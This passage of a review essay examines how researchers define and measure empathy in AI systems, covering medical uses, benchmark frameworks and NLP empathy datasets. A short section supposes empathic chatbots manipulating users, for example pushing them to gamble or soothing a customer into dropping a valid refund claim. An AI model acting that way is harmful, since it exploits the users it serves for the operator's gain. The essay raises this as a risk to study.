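
Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, make the argument specifically about AI. They list 17 distinctions that researchers have drawn in defining empathy, which they call "fine cuts", and ask which ones a given system needs, without trying to establish which definition is the true one.

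Several of the distinctions concern whether the empathizer must know what the other person perceives, believes, feels, or some combination of these. In the Sally-Anne test, a standard test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, one must know what she saw and therefore believes, but nothing about her feelings. Another test asks people to name the emotion in a photograph of a face, which requires recognizing a feeling without knowing what the person saw or believes. Researchers have used both as tests of empathy, although someone could pass either one and fail the other.

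Definitions also differ on how the empathizer must come to know what another person feels. Some theorists hold that people understand a feeling by having a similar one. Others accept any method that gives the right answer, which for a machine could include a statistical model.

Only some definitions of empathy require reading the other person's feelings correctly. By many accounts, a man who wrongly thinks his neighbour is sad, feels for her and brings her soup has shown empathy. Schaich Borg and Read suspect that people will be less generous to machines, because a person gets credit for trying to understand, while a system that nobody believes is trying gets credit only for being right.

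Researchers also disagree about whether empathy requires consciousness. One philosopher requires the empathizer to be consciously aware of the other person's state and of what that state feels like. But neuroscientists often treat emotional contagion, in which people automatically pick up each other's moods, as the core of empathy. Contagion doesn't require that awareness, or even knowing whose feeling it is.

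The remaining distinctions concern motivation, action, communication and effect. Some definitions require a wish to relieve the other person's need, and some require actual help. Definitions from medicine and therapy often require the empathizer to convey understanding successfully, and one writer quoted by Schaich Borg and Read makes the receiver "the sole judge of empathy". Research on customer service adds an unusual requirement, showing humility or vulnerability. In one hospitality study, an AI system that had made a mistake told customers, "Sorry, I know you must think I am stupid". The researchers classed this as empathic and expected it to make customers more patient.

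### Three medical uses

Schaich Borg and Read apply the list to three kinds of medical AI. A *question answerer* replies to medical questions online. Its replies should leave people receptive to the information, inclined to follow the advice and willing to ask again. A *care assistant* helps elderly, disabled or cognitively impaired people with reminders, encouragement and practical problems. Their example is ElliQ, a robot that New York State has used to remind older people to take their medication. A *care provider* does work such as psychotherapy or the long-term treatment of chronic illness, in which the patient is supposed to feel truly cared for.

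The table summarizes their assessment. "Imitation may help" means that the system could benefit from responding as if it had the quality, without having it.

| Ability | Question answerer | Care assistant | Care provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the user's beliefs and feelings | Helpful | Required | Required |
| Knows what the user can see and hear | Not required | Required | Required |
| Makes accurate inferences about the user | Helpful | Required | Helpful |
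| Is conscious of what it knows | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Has feelings directed at the user's welfare | Imitation may help | Imitation may help | Required |
| Has an appropriate motivation | Imitation may help | Imitation may help | Required |
| Communicates its understanding | Required | Required | Required |
| Acts appropriately | Required | Required | Required |
| Has the intended effect on the user | Required | Required | Required |

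The definitions differ because each use requires a system to detect different things about the user. A system that answers questions may only need to detect whether the user feels good or bad about something, which is enough to choose a suitable tone. "It's natural to be concerned" acknowledges a worry without claiming to share it, and Schaich Borg and Read think that sentences like this partly explain why people found ChatGPT's medical answers more empathic than physicians'. A care assistant that guides a disoriented man home has to determine whether he has noticed the traffic and can hear its instructions, and a kind tone won't make up for getting that wrong.

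The requirement for consciousness depends heavily on how Schaich Borg and Read describe the care provider. They stipulate that the patient must feel truly cared for and that the system must not mislead the patient. A patient who believes that an unfeeling system cares is mistaken, so only a system that really cares can meet both conditions, and nobody knows how to build one. But Schaich Borg and Read accept that it is reasonable to question whether patients need to feel cared for to benefit. If patients who know that a chatbot feels nothing recover just as well with it, a health service could drop the requirement that patients feel cared for, and the remaining requirements for a care provider would be much closer to those for a care assistant.

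Two systems can have the same average empathy score but suit different uses. Suppose testers grade two systems from 0 to 10 on accurate understanding and on warmth. One gets 9 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, and the other gets 3 and 9, so both average 6. The accurate system is the safer guide for the disoriented man, while the warm one might be adequate for reassuring people who ask routine questions, if its medical information is sound. Raising the pass mark for the average wouldn't help, because extra warmth could still make up for poor accuracy. The testers need to set a minimum for each ability the use requires, which they can't do until they know the use.

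The argument is weakest on what each use requires. Schaich Borg and Read worked out the entries in their table largely by reasoning about each job, and they say researchers don't yet have enough evidence to know which abilities are necessary, helpful or harmful in which context. For instance, some users may find sympathy from an AI assistant annoyingly insincere and prefer a system that anticipates what they need, although many people assume that users want sympathy. Experiments that vary the task have since begun to test whether people want different replies for different purposes.

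### Does the word still mean anything?

If every use has its own definition, "empathetic" may end up meaning no more than "good at the job". Schaich Borg and Read's own examples support this worry. One is a self-driving car that infers what other drivers intend and what those drivers think the car intends. The car needs to know about emotions only as far as they affect driving (angry drivers tend to go faster, for example), and most people would call that good driving rather than empathy.

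Some philosophers would keep a single, demanding concept of empathy. In *Into Your (S)Kin*, Søvsø and Burckhardt (2021) argue for a comprehensive conception that includes knowledge, feeling and motivation. They treat an embodied emotional response to other people as its distinctive feature. Neither the car nor a chatbot that feels nothing would meet that definition. Heyers and colleagues also keep a common definition, based on the four elements Eklund and Meranius identified, but add that psychological and physiological circumstances shape how people express empathy.

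Schaich Borg and Read reply that empathy is an umbrella term, and that each use needs a particular selection of the abilities under it. *The Nature of Empathy*, a philosophical survey, also separates the dimensions of the concept instead of stipulating a definition. This reply doesn't fully justify keeping the word, because a list that covers predicting traffic and apologising for being stupid excludes very little. But the measurements can still be sound, since a car maker can test whether its system predicts what other drivers will do, and a clinic can test whether patients feel understood, whatever either of them calls the result. The danger is that someone will compare the two results because both are called an "empathy score", so anyone who publishes such a score has to publish its definition too.

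### Who chooses the definition?

Developers who may define empathy for themselves can choose a definition that their product already meets. They can also choose one that serves the company at the user's expense. Schaich Borg and Read describe this risk themselves. Siena, a company that sells customer service chatbots, advertises "human empathy in every interaction", but empathy in customer service is largely meant to improve figures such as customer retention. A system that understands its users well can also be better at pushing them to gamble more than they can afford or give up private information. If the definition requires only an intended effect on the user, a chatbot that soothes a customer into dropping a valid refund claim could count as highly empathic.

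Their remedy is disclosure. Developers would publish something like a nutrition label, listing which of the 17 abilities the system has and which it lacks. This would make an empty claim of "human empathy" easier to challenge, but it leaves the developer to decide which abilities matter. Schaich Borg and Read regard it as an open question what kind of transparency would be enough. They also point out that some users, such as people with dementia, may not understand that they are talking to a machine at all. (OpenAI partly funds Schaich Borg's research.)

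Requiring a single definition would stop developers from picking a convenient one only if people could agree on it. Developers can already choose from dozens of definitions in the literature and cite a reputable psychologist for their choice. A definition tied to a use at least gives critics something to check, because they can ask whether a bereaved customer needs what the company measured. The check would be stronger if people other than the developer, such as patients, clinicians or customers, helped write the requirements before anyone saw the system's scores.

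### Must empathy involve feeling?

Some people object that a system without feelings has no empathy to measure. According to *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024), writers on empathic AI seem to agree that current language models can't have emotional empathy, because it requires experiencing another person's feelings. The paper also notes that a model could fake it effectively. This makes the objection more pressing, because a patient could get all the signs of concern from a system that has none.

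Schaich Borg and Read agree that today's systems don't care about people the way people care about each other. They say a care provider needs real feelings, but deny that every use does. A person with bleach in their eye needs correct instructions and a reason to keep reading. People responded well to ChatGPT's "I'm sorry to hear that", although ChatGPT cannot feel sorry. On this view, the objection supports separate definitions, because it applies much more strongly to some uses than to others.

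Researchers can score expressed and perceived empathy without settling what a model feels. *SENSE-7* (2025) cites scholars who prefer to study observable behaviour, partly because talk of inner states encourages users to imagine that a machine has them. But a lonely user may want someone to care, which a perfect score for behaviour wouldn't provide. Schaich Borg and Read worry that some people will turn to such a system for lack of anything better, and end up feeling more alone and less deserving of human compassion.

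Someone who insists that empathy requires feeling can still accept the practical proposal. They would give the question answerer's ability another name, perhaps "considerate communication", and test it in the same way.

### Dropping the word

Hall and Schwartz prefer narrower terms, which are an alternative to giving "empathy" a separate definition for each use. In their essay for SPSP, they mention that some researchers wonder whether to keep using the word at all. Most empathy questionnaires don't contain it, and researchers apply it only when they total the scores.

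Applied to a chatbot, this advice would mean reporting "names the user's emotion correctly" or "offers condolences" instead of "shows empathy". These narrower descriptions make it much harder to mistake a result about one ability for a result about another, and they keep the flattering word "empathy" out of the advertising.

However, narrower terms are also disputed. *An emotion-differentiated perspective on empathy with the emotion specific empathy questionnaire* lists perspective-taking, empathic accuracy and theory of mind as other names for cognitive empathy. Schaich Borg and Read say that researchers usually regard theory of mind as only one of the functions that contribute to cognitive empathy. The meanings of "compassion" and "sympathy" are no more settled. A plain description of the behaviour avoids these disputes better than a technical term does.

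Precise vocabulary also doesn't determine what a system should do. A phone company may know exactly how often its chatbot asks customers about their feelings and still not know whether that is too often. The company needs narrower terms to state its requirements and a description of the chatbot's use to decide which terms apply, so Hall and Schwartz's proposal works best combined with a separate definition for each use.

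### One framework for every model

Formánek and Sotolář (2024), in *Quantitative Assessment of Intersectional Empathetic Bias and Understanding*, take the opposite approach. They blame loose definitions for poor datasets and unreliable tests, and propose a single framework, JaEm-ST, for conversational systems in general. It measures three things:

- **Cognitive empathy:** how correctly the system understands the other person's state.
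- **Affective empathy:** how closely the system's own state matches the state it has understood, an idea they take from Coll and colleagues.
- **Appropriateness:** how well the response suits the state the system has understood.

A system that misreads someone can therefore still get credit for responding suitably to what it believed.

The tests use conversation templates with blanks. In one, Jane tells her yoga instructor, Carl, that she has praised food she didn't like and feels she has lost her integrity. According to the background, she adores her parrot, and her happiness about a gift for it made her less critical. The researchers fill the blanks with different combinations of race, education, religion, age, economic status, sexuality and pronouns. They assume that a model should understand Jane equally well whichever details they insert, so they treat a difference in scores between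 groups as a sign of bias.

For cognitive empathy, the model chooses which of five replies shows the deepest understanding. For affective empathy and appropriateness, it writes Carl's reply. The researchers estimate affective empathy from the emotional qualities of the words, a method they consider unreliable, and score appropriateness with EPITOME's three dimensions.

The researchers tried the framework on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-gemma, using 243 versions of each of two conversation templates. Llama picked the intended answer 29% of the time on one template and 35% on the other. Zephyr picked it 1% and 10% of the time. Random choice among the five answers would give 20%, so Zephyr consistently preferred other answers. Differences between social groups were small, and the researchers didn't find the differences in understanding that they expected. They acknowledge that using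 only two conversations is a limitation, so the results provide little evidence about either model's empathy in general.

Unlike separate definitions, the framework has everyone measure the same three things, so they can compare models. It also allows different thresholds for different social groups if some kinds of response suit a group better. But the use still matters, as the answer key illustrates. The intended reply tells Jane that the parrot's gift made her so happy that she complimented the chef. Another option assures her that her integrity isn't lost and asks how she feels now. The intended reply explains her behaviour better, but a friend who wants to comfort her might reasonably choose the reassurance. The instructions reflect this difference, since they call for the deepest understanding, "not necessarily the most empathetic" reply. A developer could keep the three measures and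 set different minimums for each use, but would then have to make the same decisions that separate definitions require.

### Writing the definition out in full

A definition for a particular use is only helpful if someone can write it down precisely. Agarwal and colleagues tried to do so for "digital empathy" and, as a comparison, for hate-based rhetoric. They wrote each definition in a fixed format called a concept spec. It contains *patterns*, sentences with blanks that describe how the concept shows up in text. Each blank, or *slot*, has a list of permitted *values* with definitions. The spec also defines its key terms and cites a theory to justify each pattern.

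One of their patterns for hate-based rhetoric describes text that refers to a *target group* and conveys a *hate expression* towards it. The target group slot can take values such as religion or disability, and the hate expression slot can take values such as a slur or a negative stereotype. A similar pattern for the phone company's bereavement desk might be "a reply that acknowledges *the loss* and gives *the next step*". The next step slot could take the values "names the document needed", "confirms the closure" and "refers the customer to a person". An annotator would then mark each value as present or absent, which is far easier to check than a general impression of warmth.

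Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of each definition. For the *direct* version, they gave OpenAI's o3 model a description of the task, the format and the criteria for a good definition. For the *multi-agent* version, the same model wrote a literature report, played a panel of experts who proposed features over several rounds, then drafted and criticised the definition. The researchers wrote the *reference* version themselves by translating existing work into the format, which for empathy was the seven-part scale from SENSE-7.

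An expert on human-AI relationships scored the three empathy versions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The last three rows concern the documents behind a definition, which the direct version doesn't have.

| Quality | Direct | Multi-agent | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of turning into a measurement | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Traceable decisions and sources | – | 2 | 5 |
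| Completeness | – | 4 | 4 |
| Relevance to those affected | – | 4 | 4 |

The simplest method produced the clearest definition, while the elaborate method's definition drew finer distinctions but was hard to understand. The multi-agent process was meant to make decisions traceable, but its discussion log ran to more than a hundred pages, too many for the expert to check thoroughly. The reference version scored low partly because of the translation. SENSE-7 gave few definitions for its rating levels, and its scale was not written for this format.

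One AI-written definition was far too specific. Under it, text counted as emotional support if it contained "here for you", "listen" or "understand", so "I don't understand your request" would count, but "I'll stay on the line until the ambulance comes" would not.

### How much the versions had in common

Two definitions can use different words and still draw the same distinctions. To find out how far they did, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 764 chatbot replies under each empathy version, marking every value as present or absent. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the labels from one version using the labels from another, and tested it on replies that it hadn't seen. For each predicted value, they calculated

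$$\text{recoverability} = 1 - \frac{CE}{H}$$

The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about a label when one knows only how common it is. The cross-entropy $CE$ is the average uncertainty that remains after using the other version's labels to predict it, with a penalty for confident mistakes. A recoverability of 1 means that one version's labels completely determine the other's, and 0 means that they don't help. For example, a value that applies to half of the replies has an entropy of 1 bit, so if the predictions have a cross-entropy of 0.8 bits, recoverability is 0.2. The overall figure gives more weight to values with more uncertainty.

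Recoverability between the empathy versions ranged from 0.12 to 0.32, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric. Among the empathy versions, it was highest between the two written by AI, at 0.28 and 0.32, and was between 0.12 and 0.17 for every comparison with the reference version.

These figures are easier to interpret as rates of correct guesses. If a value applies to half of the replies, and the predictions are well calibrated and equally confident each time, a recoverability of 0.12 means guessing correctly about 70% of the time, 0.32 means about 82%, and 0.51 means about 89%, compared with 50% by chance. So the empathy definitions had something in common, but researchers couldn't substitute labels made under one definition for labels made under another.

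Low recoverability shows that two definitions divide up a concept differently, not that either is wrong. The gap between empathy and hate-based rhetoric may also have other causes. Random labelling errors can't be predicted, so they lower recoverability even between identical definitions, and the empathy labels may contain more of them. When a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeated the labelling, its kappa with GPT-5.4 was 0.40 to 0.48 for the empathy versions and 0.59 to 0.68 for the hate versions. The statistical model was also trained on fewer examples for empathy, 764 against 2,000. Empathy may well be harder to pin down than hate-based rhetoric, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

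The expert scores need similar caution. Only one expert judged each concept, so it's unknown whether a second would have agreed that the direct version was clear. Both experts co-authored the paper and could often tell which method had produced which version, though neither helped to produce the definitions or analyse the results. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the definitions leads to better ratings of replies, or whether developers would find them useful.

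Each expert spent about 15 hours assessing three versions of one concept, which suggests how much expert time separate definitions would take if companies checked them properly. AI drafts could reduce the work of writing them, but people would still have to find the contradictions and bad rules. The experiment also did not test the main argument, because all the versions defined digital empathy in general. In a direct test, several teams would write definitions for one use, such as the bereavement desk, and researchers would measure recoverability between them. If much of the disagreement about empathy comes from missing context, those definitions should predict one another better than the general ones did.

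## What language datasets label as empathy

A definition of empathy affects a model only after somebody turns it into labels. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, do this with datasets, collections of texts with labels or scores. They train programs to predict the labels or imitate the texts, and reuse the labels and rating questions to test new models. In five well-known datasets, "empathy" refers to different things, from a news reader's private feelings to a counsellor's questions.

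### The 2022 audit

Lahnala and colleagues reviewed this research in 2022. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP papers, for "empath" and found 90 papers, 69 of which investigated empathy. They added some papers from other venues, left out 14 competition entries, and coded 48 papers for how they described and measured empathy.

| How the paper described empathy | Papers |
|---|---|
| No description | 8 |
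| No description, but the task or system implies a rough one | 10 |
| A vague description, or one that blurs empathy with other concepts | 10 |
| An account of how certain behaviours relate to empathy | 3 |
| A short definition with an explicit basis in theory | 9 |
| A thorough definition with a basis in theory | 8 |

In the top three rows, 28 papers (58%) define empathy vaguely or not at all, though ten of these imply a definition, usually something like "recognise the user's emotion and respond suitably".

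The measures were narrower than the definitions. Nineteen papers used a single label or rating that covered only emotional empathy, eight used a single rating without specifying the kind of empathy, and three used a single rating for emotional and cognitive empathy together. Only eight papers used several items that covered both. Of the remaining ten, four took their labels from rules of thumb, two labelled only who was seeking and who was giving empathy, and four had no human evaluation.

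Lahnala and colleagues make three criticisms of empathy research. First, many definitions are missing or too loose, so some papers use "empathy" interchangeably with "sympathy" or hardly distinguish it from recognising emotions. Second, they doubt that the measurements are valid, because researchers who haven't defined what they are measuring can't show that they measured it. Even papers with detailed definitions often used a single rating of emotional empathy. Third, the field works on too few tasks, mostly chatbots and social media analysis, and neglects the effort to understand another person's situation. Many systems detect a feeling and answer in a matching tone, but Xie and Pu, whom Lahnala and colleagues cite, found that empathetic listeners often respond to sadness or anger with a question.

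The audit's counts directly support the complaints about definitions and measures. The complaint about tasks is partly a judgement about priorities. Lahnala and colleagues want researchers to work less on empathetic chatbots and more on clinical and educational tools, such as simulated patients with whom students can practise breaking bad news, but a researcher could accept every count and still prefer to build chatbots.

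Later reviews found similar problems. In *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals*, Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2023) searched ten databases and analysed 82 papers, in a version that runs to May 2025. The most common labels were "empathic" and "not empathic", and some papers adopted no formal definition of empathy. In *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024) surveyed 21 systems that write empathetic replies. Their most serious criticism was that studies tend to rely on a single empathy score that other researchers can't reproduce. The reviews don't show whether practice has improved since the 2022 audit, because Hasan and colleagues covered only the detection of empathy, while the audit also covered systems that write replies.

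Researchers sometimes create finer labels and then merge them. Hasan and colleagues describe a set of 440 essays by pre-medical students about simulated doctor-patient meetings. Dey and Girju labelled passages in these essays as cognitive empathy, affective empathy, helpful behaviour or none of these. They later combined the first three labels into "empathic", but also distinguished between passages that expressed empathy, gave medical information, did both or did neither. A phone company could use the same distinction to find replies that offer condolences but omit the document the customer needs.

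### Labels from the writer and the speaker

*Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories* (Buechel, Buffone and colleagues, 2018) introduced Empathic Reactions, a dataset whose labels come from the people who wrote the text. It began with 403 online workers, who each read five news articles chosen at random from 418 that two psychology students had selected as likely to evoke empathy. After each article, the workers rated their own feelings from 1 to 7 on Batson's adjectives, six for concern and eight for distress, and then wrote a short message about the article as if to a friend. The message's empathy score was the average of the concern ratings, and its distress score was the average of the distress ratings. One worker who was sorry that someone's parents were splitting up scored 4.8 for empathy. Another, who mocked a vandal for smashing Donald Trump's star on the Hollywood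 Walk of Fame, scored 1.0.

Buechel and colleagues chose this method because they consider a third party's guess about a writer's feelings weak evidence. But the score describes the writer, whose feelings may not show in the text. Their best program predicted the empathy scores from the messages with a correlation of .40, which leaves 84% of the variation unexplained. A newer program might find more clues in the wording. The workers were also writing about the people in the news, not to them, so a high score doesn't mean the message would comfort someone seeking support.

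Each conversation in EmpatheticDialogues is labelled with the emotion one person described, and nobody scored the other person's replies for empathy when the dataset was built. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, had 810 online workers hold 24,850 short conversations. One worker, the speaker, picked one of 32 emotions, such as "proud" or "afraid", and wrote about a time they had felt it. The speaker then told the story to another worker, the listener, who saw neither the emotion nor what the speaker had written. Developers who train a model on the listeners' replies are assuming that the listeners were empathetic because the instructions asked them to be.

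Rashkin and colleagues tested models with a separate question, for which raters scored each model's replies from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) on whether they showed "understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience". The question appeared under the heading "Empathy/Sympathy", although many psychologists separate the two. The question covers recognition of feelings but not whether the reply helped, and a rater who sees warmth without understanding has nowhere else to record it.

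The same raters also scored relevance, meaning whether a reply was appropriate and on topic. Across the 16 model versions that Rashkin and colleagues report, average empathy and average relevance correlate at about .97. Some correlation is expected, because a better model improves on both measures and an off-topic reply rarely shows understanding. But with a correlation this high, the average empathy scores add almost no information to the average relevance scores. A test of discriminant validity would need replies that are relevant but cold, or warm but off topic.

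Debnath and Conlan published a critical analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a source of empathetic conversation in 2023. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025), which compares nine datasets, cites their analysis to support the view that any natural conversation between people could involve empathy. On that view, choosing emotional conversations doesn't separate empathetic replies from others, so someone still has to examine the replies.

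Other researchers have since classified the listeners' replies in parts of the dataset. One group sorted listeners' sentences into nine intentions, including sympathising, encouraging and suggesting, and found that questioning was the most frequent. Another sorted the listeners' questions by purpose. Most of the twelve purposes are kind, such as offering relief or expressing concern, but they also include "moralize speaker" and "pass judgement". Anyone who trains a model on all the listeners' replies will therefore include some that few people would call empathetic.

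Rashkin and colleagues left open how a system should balance empathy with staying on topic or providing information. Striking that balance is the main difficulty at a service desk, and a single question about feelings can't help with it.

### Labels for what a reply does

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPITOME, which labels the wording of a reply. The posts and replies came from TalkLife, a peer support platform, and from mental health forums on Reddit. Eight trained workers rated each reply from 0 to 2 on EPITOME's three scales. The examples below are replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

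| Point | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: understanding of the seeker's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: interest in what the seeker hasn't said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

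Replies that only give advice or facts score 0 on all three points, as do insults. Sharma and colleagues follow older scales for therapists in this rule, which makes some sense for a forum where people come to be heard, but much less when a seeker has asked a factual question.

The workers used the scale unevenly. Of the 10,143 replies, 76% got a 0 for explorations, and only 6% got a 2 for emotional reactions. For interpretations, 26% got a 2 but 3% got a 1, so the workers used that scale almost as a yes-or-no question.

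Codes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people change their behaviour, also describe what a reply does. Experts working for Welivita and Pu labelled sentences in Reddit replies with 14 behaviours, which Lahnala and colleagues list in their comparison. Nine fit the method: affirming, supporting, giving information, asking open and closed questions, making simple and complex reflections, emphasising the other person's autonomy, and advising with permission. Five go against it: advising without permission, disclosing something about oneself, directing, warning and confronting.

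Reflections come closest to what psychologists call cognitive empathy. In an example that Lahnala and colleagues reprint in the 2022 audit, a heart patient admits that pain during exercise scared them, and the counsellor replies, "It reminds you of your heart attack." This is a complex reflection because the counsellor adds a meaning the patient hadn't stated. Under EPITOME, it would probably count as a strong interpretation.

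The two schemas score other replies differently. Sharma and colleagues count "I also have anxiety attacks" as a strong interpretation if the writer goes on to describe the terror, because sharing a similar experience can convey understanding. In motivational interviewing, the same reply is self-disclosure, which counts against the speaker. Giving information is consistent with motivational interviewing but receives no credit under EPITOME. A developer who trained a model to score well on one schema could therefore lower its score on the other without changing how much the model understands.

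These disagreements reflect each schema's purpose. A counsellor who talks about personal troubles takes time from the client, while someone on a peer support forum may be glad to find a person with the same problem. Neither rule was written for other settings, such as a phone company's customer service.

### Six appraisals in one number

*Condolence and Empathy in Online Communities* (Zhou and Jurgens, 2020) uses a stricter definition of empathy than the other datasets. Its definition requires an observer to appraise a situation in the same way as the person in distress. The underlying theory has six appraisals: how pleasant the situation is, how much effort it will take, how much attention it demands, who is responsible for it, how much control the person has, and how certain the person is about what is happening or will follow.

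If a man blames himself for his father's death, "You did nothing wrong" is a kind reply, but it differs from his own appraisal of his responsibility, so by this definition it shows a gap in empathy. "You keep thinking you should have called the doctor sooner" matches his appraisal more closely, though he might find it harder to read.

Zhou and Jurgens then had two trained raters consider all six appraisals together and give each condolence a single score from 1 to 5. The score doesn't show which appraisals the writer got right, so a 3 could mean that the writer understood the seeker's sorrow but misjudged who was responsible, or the reverse. *Modeling Empathetic Alignment in Conversation* (2024) avoids this by labelling each appraisal separately in 9,284 Reddit conversations, for both the seeker and the person who replies. Researchers can then see where the two people's views of a situation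 differ.

Zhou and Jurgens used a program to estimate empathy in a much larger set of condolences and found that people in distress thanked others less often for deeply empathetic messages. They preferred compassionate, positive ones, contrary to what researchers have observed in person. Sharma and colleagues, however, found that messages rated more empathetic by a program trained on EPITOME labels received more positive feedback from people seeking support on TalkLife. The definitions may explain part of this conflict, since EPITOME gives points for compassion itself, while Zhou and Jurgens scored shared appraisals. The platforms also differ, and public thanks are only a rough sign that a message helped. Developers therefore can't assume that messages with higher "empathy" scores will make users more grateful.

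### One reply under five schemas

The customer from the opening example writes, "My father died last week and I need to cancel his phone contract." Suppose a service-desk model replies: "I'm very sorry about your father. You must have a lot to sort out this week. Send me a copy of the death certificate and I'll close the account today. There's no cancellation fee." A careful rater might label the reply like this:

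| Schema | Result |
|---|---|
| Empathic Reactions | No score, because only the writer can supply one |
| EmpatheticDialogues, labels in the dataset | "Sad" or "devastated" for the customer, and nothing for the reply |
| EmpatheticDialogues, rating question | Perhaps 3 out of 5 |
| EPITOME | Emotional reactions 1, interpretations 2, explorations 0 |
| Condolence | One number, perhaps 2 or 3 out of 5 |
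| Motivational interviewing | Support, complex reflection, directing, giving information |

Empathic Reactions labels a text with the writer's ratings of their own feelings, so it can't score the reply if a model wrote it. A human clerk could fill in Batson's scale after sending the reply, but researchers have no agreed way to interpret a model's answers about its own tenderness. A program trained on the dataset would still produce a number, but that number would be a guess at how a person who wrote the same words to a friend about a news story would have rated their own feelings.

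The labels in EmpatheticDialogues can't be used to score the reply either, since they describe the customer. Only the separate rating question applies, and raters would have to infer the customer's feelings from a message that mentions none. With the Condolence schema, raters would similarly have to guess the customer's appraisals before comparing them with the ones in the model's reply. The reply describes the situation as unpleasant and requiring effort, but the customer hasn't revealed whether the death was sudden or whether anyone was to blame.

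EPITOME gives three clear scores, but none of them measures practical help. Without its last two sentences, the model's reply would get the same scores but wouldn't tell the customer how to close the account. Without the first two, it would get 0 on all three, the same as an insult. The model could gain two points by adding an intrusive question such as "Are you feeling lonely without him?"

The motivational-interviewing codes do cover the practical sentences. "Send me a copy of the death certificate" would probably be coded as directing, which counts against the model, even though it is the sentence the customer most needs. Counsellors avoid giving orders because clients have to decide for themselves whether to change, but this customer has already decided to cancel and wants to know how. The codes also don't provide an overall empathy score, so anyone who wants one has to invent a rule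 for combining them.

### Whether classifiers use the seeker's message

Most of these schemas require a rater to consider what the seeker wrote. A program trained on the resulting labels may instead learn to rely on phrases such as "that must be terrible", since they usually follow bad news and usually get high scores.

In *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) built a deliberately simple program to test whether such systems take context into account. The program compares a reply with a small set of empathetic examples and never sees the message that the reply answers. It did about as well as earlier systems on standard benchmarks, and it beat the best existing systems by 16.7 points at picking out the words that justify an empathy label.

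This result shows that a program can do well on the benchmarks without the seeker's message, but not that the other systems ignored it. Sharma and colleagues, for example, designed their classifier to read both the seeker's post and the reply. Lee and colleagues therefore also wrote new seeker messages that changed the meaning of a reply, and the existing systems still labeled the reply as empathetic.

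Suppose the customer in the phone example had written instead, "My father is moving in with us and I need to add him to my contract." The reply "I'm very sorry about your father" would be bizarre, but a classifier that detects only sympathetic phrases would give it the same score as before. Ordinary test data contain few such mismatches, because people rarely offer condolences for good news. A faulty chatbot might do this regularly, and a developer relying on such a classifier would not notice.

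The systems in this experiment were specialised classifiers. An LLM judge that reads the whole conversation may do much better. Researchers can test this with the same method, by changing the seeker's message but not the reply and seeing whether the score changes.

### Training on one dataset before another

If two datasets label much the same quality, training a program on one should help it learn the other. According to the 2022 audit by Lahnala and colleagues, an earlier study by Wu and others found that EmpatheticDialogues and a second dataset with rule-of-thumb labels were not enough to predict empathy in motivational interviews.

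Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*. The figures that follow come from its preprint, *The Muddy Waters*. The researchers used 18 tasks from nine English datasets, including the five described above. Each task is to predict one set of labels, so EPITOME supplies three tasks and EmpatheticDialogues several. Some labels are for empathy, and others are for something related, such as an emotion or which person is speaking.

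They used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. For each pair of tasks, the procedure had four steps:

1. Leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of extra layers on one task, such as EPITOME's explorations.
2. Add another set of layers on top and train the combination on the target task, such as the Condolence ratings.
3. Test the result on Condolence examples that the model hasn't seen.
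4. Compare its score with that of a model trained only on the Condolence ratings.

Each of the 18 tasks served as preparation for each of the other 17, which gives 18 × 17 = 306 ordered pairs. The order matters because explorations might help with condolences even if the reverse isn't true.

Training a model on another task first rarely produced statistically significant gains, and significant losses were much more common. For example, a model trained only on EPITOME's interpretations task had an F1 score of .63 (F1 measures how well a program assigns labels, and 1 is perfect). After earlier training on any of the other 17 tasks, the score fell to between .55 and .61. Results for condolence ratings varied more. The model's predictions correlated with the human ratings at .43 without earlier training, at .49 after training on empathy in conversations about the news, and at .25 after training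 on types of question in EmpatheticDialogues.

### What predicted success

Two of the researchers rated every task from 1 to 5 on three qualities: how detailed its definition of empathy was, how closely its labels followed that definition, and how likely empathy was to appear in that kind of text. Condolence got 5 for its definition but 2 for its labels, because its raters had merged six appraisals into one number. EPITOME's tasks got 3 for both. Predicting the speaker's emotion in EmpatheticDialogues got 2 for its definition and 1 for its labels.

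Lahnala and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict how much the earlier training would help or harm. Its inputs were the differences between the two tasks' ratings, along with practical features such as dataset size and text similarity. To find out how heavily the predictions relied on each feature, they shuffled its values at random and measured the fall in R², the share of variation that the statistical model explains.

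| Feature | Fall in R² when shuffled |
|---|---|
| Detail of the definition | 0.40 |
| How closely the labels follow the definition | 0.29 |
| Source of the data, such as Reddit | 0.23 |
| Kind of text, such as essay or conversation | 0.18 |
| Likelihood of empathy in that kind of text | 0.11 |
| Number of labels | 0.09 |
| Number of examples | 0.03 |
| Similarity of the datasets' text | 0.001 |

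The low figure for text similarity is surprising, because earlier research on other language tasks found that such similarity helped predict transfer. But the setting still mattered, since the source and the kind of text both ranked above the number of examples.

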